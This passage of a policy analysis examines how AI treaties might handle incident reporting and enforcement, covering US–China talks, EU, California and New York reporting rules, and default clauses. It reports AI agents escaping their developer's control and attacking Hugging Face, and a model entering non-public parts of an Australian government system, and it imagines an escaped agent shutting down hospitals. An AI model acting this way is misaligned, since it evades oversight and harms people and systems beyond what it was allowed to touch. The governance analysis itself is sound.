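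Other delays come from difficulty identifying the problem and have little to do with secrecy. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea around December 2013, but doctors there did not know it was Ebola until March 2014. A better laboratory might have helped them find out sooner, but a penalty would not have.

Prompt reporting can also be punished. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. Those bans give the next government to find a new variant a reason to delay reporting it.

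The 2024 amendments changed little of this. The United States had proposed stricter reporting deadlines in 2022, but they were not adopted in that form. Governments instead created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules, and they required the committee to be non-punitive. The amendments took effect in September 2025, so the regulations lacked even an advisory committee of this kind for more than 20 years after their adoption. The United States rejected the amendments.

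### The US–China channel

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, in talks that did not cover chip export controls. Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they had agreed to establish a channel for incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government refers to "AI incidents".

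The negotiators left the rest for later because they ran out of time. A person on the Chinese side told the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian that the two countries would take up the specifics in November. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, they still had to settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what happens if a government fails to report.

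Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerts, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

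Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI risks. Neither account mentions the channel or the agreement on "minimum guardrails" reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 24 November, an opinion piece, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

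As far as the public can tell, the channel has been promised but not yet created. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump is unlikely to want detailed rules. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What must companies report?

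A government can pass on information only about incidents it knows of, and most AI incidents will happen inside companies. Three sets of rules require, or will soon require, developers of the most advanced models to report incidents.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, basic rights or critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
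| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely California's list | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only Europe's penalty is large enough to worry a leading developer. California fines only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so its maximum fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue. The deadlines suit regulators who want to learn from accidents, but a report that arrives after 15 days, or even 72 hours, comes too late for a foreign government deciding whether it is under attack.

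### Who had to be told about Hugging Face?

People who call for incident reporting have in mind events like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents, but the reporting rules fit that attack poorly.

California's law was in force, but it covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and no deaths or injuries were reported. It would also have required OpenAI to report the incident within 15 days if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so the duty could depend on what the test was for.

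The European code gives companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. If the agents were using a model that OpenAI had not yet released in Europe, the company could argue that the duty did not apply. The attack also came shortly before the Commission could impose fines, and New York's law had not taken effect. Hugging Face may have had a separate duty to tell a European data regulator within 72 hours, but only if the agents had reached personal data.

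OpenAI could therefore plausibly have concluded that it had no legal duty to tell any government. The public cannot easily check whether it told one, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and European regulators keep them confidential. None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to warn a company attacked by the developer's model, though that company needs the warning most. The nuclear convention, by contrast, gives priority to warning those who may be affected.

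An incident in Australia was closer to what a treaty would cover. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of a government service for Medicare statistics in June during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the server had been in China, officials there would have had good reason to suspect American spies, and the incident channel, if it existed, would have been the obvious place to explain what had happened.

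### Which details have to come first?

A reporting channel is useless without a contact point, and naming one takes little time. Governments should name theirs when they sign, which they could do under provisional application.

Defining a reportable incident is harder, but it can't wait either. According to Huxiu, researchers at the British institute CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI systems going out of control in July 2026 alone. If governments had to report them all, most alerts would go unread, and if each government could choose which to report, it could leave out the embarrassing ones. Drafters could write a rough definition quickly by adapting the health regulations. A version for AI, made up here as an illustration, might ask four questions. Did the system act outside its developer's control? Could it affect people or computers in another country? Might that country mistake the event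 for an attack? Could other developers' models fail in the same way? A government would report any incident with at least two yeses. The Hugging Face attack would easily qualify, since people in many countries download models from the site.

Drafters also need to set a deadline, measured in hours, for the first notice, which can be short and incomplete. A government could first report that an American AI agent had entered a network without orders, and explain the cause weeks later.

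Protection for those who report has to be in place from the start, because they cannot take back an admission. In 1975, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots did not trust the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports the next year. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, provided it was not a crime and did not cause an accident. The system has since collected more than two million reports. For AI, a treaty could forbid governments to use a prompt notice as evidence against the country or company that sent it, while letting them use anything they discover on their own. Employees need protection too, and California already forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers.

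Finally, each government has to make its companies report incidents to it, with penalties in national law if necessary. American companies currently report to a state office first, so the information would be slow to reach Beijing.

Governments can agree later on a severity scale, a format for full reports and a committee to review late reports. They can probably leave out international penalties altogether, at least for incidents that the other side would notice.

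### How much is the bare duty worth?

The value of a duty to report incidents depends mainly on how often warnings arrive in time. Fukushima suggests that governments usually report what others will see, so a reasonable guess is that they would give timely warning of 80% of visible incidents without enforcement and 90% with it. For incidents they could hide, 15% without enforcement seems reasonable given the ruthenium cloud. Enforcement might raise that to 50%, but hardly more, because inspectors would first have to discover the incident. All these percentages are guesses, and they assume that the agreement already contains the definition, deadline, contact points and protection.

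The time needed to close the enforcement gap is just as uncertain. The nuclear convention has gone 40 years without a compliance committee, and the health regulations took just over 20 years to get one. Europe's one-year wait for fines is a poor guide because Europe already had legislators and a regulator. Five years would be quick for a treaty. The last two columns of the table give the delay above which signing first is better.

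| Incidents | *v*/*w* | If enforcement takes 60 months | If it takes 244 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to others | 0.89 | 7 months | 27 months |
| An even mix | 0.68 | 19 months | 78 months |
| Easy to hide | 0.30 | 42 months | 171 months |

Governments would probably argue over penalties for more than seven months, so it makes sense to sign a duty to report visible incidents without including penalties. The case for omitting penalties is much weaker for hidden incidents, where better detection would help more than a bigger fine. An AI body with WHO's power to ask about unofficial reports might achieve much of this improvement in detection without judging anyone.

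The US–China agreement differs in lacking basic terms as well as enforcement. A channel with no staff and no definition might be a tenth as useful as a working one that also lacks penalties. If settling those terms first would have delayed the September announcement by two months, signing first was better only if the terms were ready by about the start of December, and they don't seem to have been. But the experts in 1986 wrote their terms in four weeks, and without the announcement there might have been no November talks.

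## How can a draft leave a gap that will be filled?

An ordinary enabling clause rewards the government that blocks it, because nothing changes until the parties agree. Drafters can't make governments agree, but they can decide what happens if governments don't. Suppose one government wants enforcement and another is reluctant, and the possible outcomes are worth this much to each (the numbers are invented):

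| | No agreement | Bare duty | Duty with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen government | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Reluctant government | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Under an ordinary enabling clause, the reluctant government gets a payoff of 5 if it blocks and 4 if it agrees, so it blocks. If the treaty ended when the parties failed to agree, blocking would get it only 2. If a ready-made enforcement chapter took effect instead, blocking would get it 4, the same as agreeing.

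### A deadline with a default

The 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining contains a deadline of this kind. A country whose company wants to start mining can ask the council of the International Seabed Authority to finish the mining rules, and the council must then do so within two years. If the council is late, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application.

Nauru used the clause in 2021, and the two years ran out in July 2023 with no rules in place. Governments then disagreed about whether the council had to approve a mining application or only consider it. The council delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* (Eco-Business). By then the company that Nauru sponsored had applied to the United States instead. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, reports that the United States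 has begun to license mining under its own law, outside the Authority.

The deadline failed because the default was unclear and relied on rules that nobody had written. A default works better if the drafters attach the full text that will apply.

### Expiry unless the missing chapter arrives

World Trade Organization (WTO) members began negotiating limits on fishing subsidies in 2001. In June 2022 they adopted part of a deal, banning subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing overfished stocks. To get consensus, they removed the article on subsidies that help fleets grow too large. But Article 12 of the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* (2022) ends the whole agreement if members do not adopt "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of its entry into force, unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise.

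The four years began only in September 2025, so members have more than seven years after adoption to finish negotiating. In November 2026 they were still brainstorming and hoped to resume proper negotiations in 2027, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026).

South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) explains how members could keep the agreement from lapsing at the deadline. They only have to adopt the missing rules by then, not ratify them. Article 12 also omits the word "effective", which was in the negotiators' instructions, so weak rules might be enough. Alternatively, the General Council could decide by consensus to keep the incomplete agreement in force. In July 2025 one member proposed removing the link between the two parts. That would now require a formal amendment, which would have been easier to avoid before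 governments started accepting the text.

In the invented payoffs, both governments do better by extending the bare duty than by letting the treaty expire. The reluctant government gets 5 rather than 2, and the keen government gets 3 rather than 0, so an extension is tempting when expiry is near. The threat to let the treaty expire works only if the keen government is prepared to carry it out. It also fails against a government that would be happy to see the treaty end. India has ratified the first part while keeping its leverage over the second, according to Governance Now's *Distinguishing Fish 1 and Fish 2* (2026), so it may have something to lose. Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation, has not ratified and would lose much less.

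The New START arms treaty ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. It expired in February 2026, and no treaty replaced it. Expiry would be more dangerous in an AI treaty, because a government that expected to win an AI race could wait for the treaty to expire without a replacement.

### Majority votes and tacit acceptance

Shipping treaties make it hard for a few governments to block technical rules. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, two thirds of the parties voting can amend an annex. The amendment then takes effect by tacit acceptance, meaning that silence counts as consent, unless enough parties object within a set period, normally at least ten months. Objections block the amendment only if they come from a third of the parties or from parties that own half the world's merchant shipping by tonnage.

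The International Maritime Organization (IMO) began using this method in the 1970s because the old one had failed. Amendments to its 1960 safety treaty needed express acceptance from two thirds of the parties, and none of the six sets that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect.

The IMO's plan to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions shows the limits of tacit acceptance. Governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 in April 2025 and had only to adopt it that October. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. It also wanted governments to accept the rules explicitly, which MARPOL allows them to require for a particular amendment. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year, which required a simple majority instead of the two thirds needed for adoption, and won by 57 votes to 49.

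Governments met again this week but did not vote on the plan. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties, including the European Union and China, still back it, but that the meeting approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks. The outline leaves new gaps because it does not set the emissions targets. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), several delegations now argue that mandatory payments do not belong in the annex. If they are right, opponents can avoid the easy amendment procedure by disputing what counts as technical.

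The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable, but the delay has moved the planned start of the rules from 2027 to 2029.

For an AI treaty, tacit acceptance suits a compute limit or a list of tests better than it suits penalties. Under a similar rule in MIRI's draft, the technical body can change definitions and methods unless the executive council vetoes the change, while amendments to the main text need the council's consensus. A treaty that copies this rule should specify who can cast the veto. If either the United States or China can veto a change alone, the rule is little better than requiring consensus.

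### Starting early and waiting for a test

An interim procedure lets a treaty body begin work while governments argue about its final powers. The fisheries agreement created a committee from the first day, and the committee held its first review of members' reports on 29 October 2026, according to WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). The agreement also exempts developing countries' subsidies in their own waters from challenge for two years, after which the exemption ends without a vote. An AI treaty could give countries without trained inspectors the same kind of grace period.

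Interim bodies can also disappoint, as the Montreal Protocol's first committee did. *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court* calls the fisheries agreement largely unenforceable. An AI committee should have real cases to handle from the start, even if it can only publish its findings.

Drafters can also make a rule take effect when a verification method passes an agreed test. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal, let countries photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. Each aircraft and its cameras first had to pass an inspection that other parties could attend. In September 2018 the United States refused to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then reversed its decision later that month. The episode shows that a party can use a technical test to block another party for political reasons.

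Drafters can reduce that risk by stating the pass mark in numbers. Suppose a monitor must catch hidden AI training runs. If it catches only 95% of them, it has less than a 5% chance of catching 59 out of 59 in independent trials. To rule out a monitor that catches only 99% with the same confidence, testers would need 299 trials without a miss. The current sensor described earlier caught 188 out of 188, which would pass the 59-trial test but fall short of the 299-trial one. The testers should come from rival countries and choose how to disguise the training.

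### MIRI's six stages

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might work up to the full agreement. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the two governments declare that neither will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They also start tracking chips and researching verification. In the second, they set up secure communication channels, warn each other before major training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports cover what the systems can do and where the data centres are, but not the models themselves.

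In the third stage, governments negotiate the training ban and the other main limits while testing ways to verify how chips are used. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. Governments use the time this gives them to work on making superintelligence safe, and they put the solutions into practice in the sixth stage.

This order avoids the worst kind of deferral, because the training ban and its inspections start together. The trials in the third stage resemble the joint nuclear experiments of 1988. But the plan has no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so a government that wants to know about its rival's data centres but doesn't want limits on its own could stay in the second stage indefinitely.

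Drafters could give the two governments a reason to begin the chip trials by making the exchange of reports expire after two years unless the trials have begun. This would help only if both governments found the reports valuable.

### Finke's rules for relaxing the limits

Finke leaves a different part unfinished, namely the conditions for relaxing the training limits. The limits apply from the start, and the parties create an organisation that has five years to propose the conditions. These must deal with catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape human control, and they need the parties' approval. If the parties cannot agree in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

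Nobody yet knows what would make advanced AI safe enough to develop, so it makes sense to settle the conditions later. Finke also found that none of the comparable treaties in a survey of arms control and environmental agreements states when its purpose has been achieved. Observing how research progresses under the limits could help the new organisation write better conditions.

However, the default favours a government that wants to resume training, because it can reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to end. Cautious governments lose more if the limits end, so they may accept weak conditions to prevent that. Finke warns that companies can spend the last year before the limits end preparing to train larger models.

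If the limits instead stayed in place until the parties accepted the conditions, the impatient government would have a reason to negotiate. But it might refuse to sign, because a rival could keep the limits in place by never agreeing to relax them, so Finke's fixed term is probably easier to accept.

Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events made it necessary. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement could suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could respond before the outsider finished building. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

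MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and the departing state must remove or disable its large chip clusters. A four-month notice period protects members better against outsiders, but gives them less warning when another member leaves with its data centres intact.

### A model clause

The following hypothetical clause covers a limit on AI training and combines several of these devices. The drafters would write Annex B in full and attach it before signature. The annex creates a committee on which an accused party has no vote, and lists what other parties may withhold from an offender, such as chips and shared research.

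1. No party shall allow anyone on its territory to train an AI model above the limit in Annex A. The technical body may lower the limit once a year. The new limit applies after 90 days unless a third of the parties object.
2. From the first day, each party shall register its large chip clusters, admit inspectors within 24 hours and switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot confirm.
3. The parties shall agree on an enforcement chapter within 18 months. If they do not, Annex B applies until they do. They may postpone this date only if all of them agree.
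4. An automatic monitor may replace inspectors at a site once that type of monitor has caught 299 out of 299 hidden training runs staged by testers from rival countries.
5. After a serious incident, any party may bring Annex B into effect for 60 days. The technical body shall decide by majority vote whether it remains in effect after that.
6. A party may leave on 12 months' notice. All its duties continue until the notice ends.

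**One party blocks the enforcement chapter.** If a government rejects every draft for 18 months, Annex B applies anyway. With the payoffs above, the blocker gets 4 whether or not it agrees, so it gains nothing by stalling. The keen government has no reason to grant a postponement, because it gets 6 by refusing. Under an expiry clause, it would have got 0 by refusing an extension.

The clause fails if the blocking country would rather leave the agreement. China might stay to keep buying foreign chips, but the threat of losing access to them would hardly sway the United States, whose companies design most of the best ones. By leaving, the United States would mainly lose other countries' restraint. If its leaders thought they could win the AI race, requiring a year's notice would give other countries time to prepare but would not keep the United States in the agreement.

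If the checking technology is late and no monitor passes the test for four years, the inspectors stay and any chips they cannot check remain off. This gives companies a reason to pay for better monitors. A company that had to idle 100,000 chips would have about $3 billion of unused hardware, based on MIRI's 2025 figure of roughly $31,000 a chip. Meanwhile, the technical body can lower the training limit as methods improve.

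The same expense would lead companies to lobby for an easier test or for withdrawal. A third of the parties could also freeze the limit while training became more efficient. Delays in the technology do the most damage in clusters that a government never registered, where the clause has no effect.

Suppose that in the seventh month, before the deadline, an AI agent escapes from a company in one country and shuts down hospitals in another. The injured country can bring Annex B into effect at once, without a new negotiation. If the inspectors find that an illegal training run led to the incident, the committee can act on it.

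But the agent may have come from a model below the limit, or from one the company trained before the treaty took effect. Then nobody broke the duty, and Annex B would strengthen enforcement of the wrong rule. A government could also exaggerate an incident to harass a rival. The 60-day limit contains that abuse, though the vote that follows could still split along political lines. Drafters would need a separate duty on the use of existing models, and a definition of "serious incident" at least as clear as the one suggested for the reporting channel.

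### Do strong defaults bring the bargaining back?

If Annex B will apply whenever talks fail, governments have reason to fight over its terms before they sign. Fearon's result that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last also applies to default terms. National parliaments would also have to approve the annex in advance, which could slow ratification. A drafter who wanted to avoid an argument about enforcement may only have moved that argument to the annex.

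This objection is largely right, but the parties may have less to argue about in a default than in a final chapter, because they can replace a default and so need only find it tolerable. Drafters can also build the default from procedures that governments already accept elsewhere, in line with the hybrid model of Villalobos and Maas.

Some extra bargaining is also worth the wait. In the terms of the break-even condition, a default pays off if it delays signature by less than

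(1 − *v*/*w*) × the number of months it takes off the closing time

Suppose a default would cut the closing time from 48 months to 18. The table uses the rough ratios from earlier sections.

| Duty signed first | *v*/*w* | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban without checks | 0.2 | 24 months |
| Training ban with basic checks | 0.7 | 9 months |
| Reporting incidents that others can see | 0.89 | 3 months |

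A strong default is therefore worth arguing over at length for a training ban that nobody checks, but hardly at all for a duty to report visible incidents. This assumes that governments will obey the default when it takes effect. A government that refuses to sign because of Annex B would probably have blocked the enforcement chapter later, and the other governments are better off learning this before they switch off their own chips.
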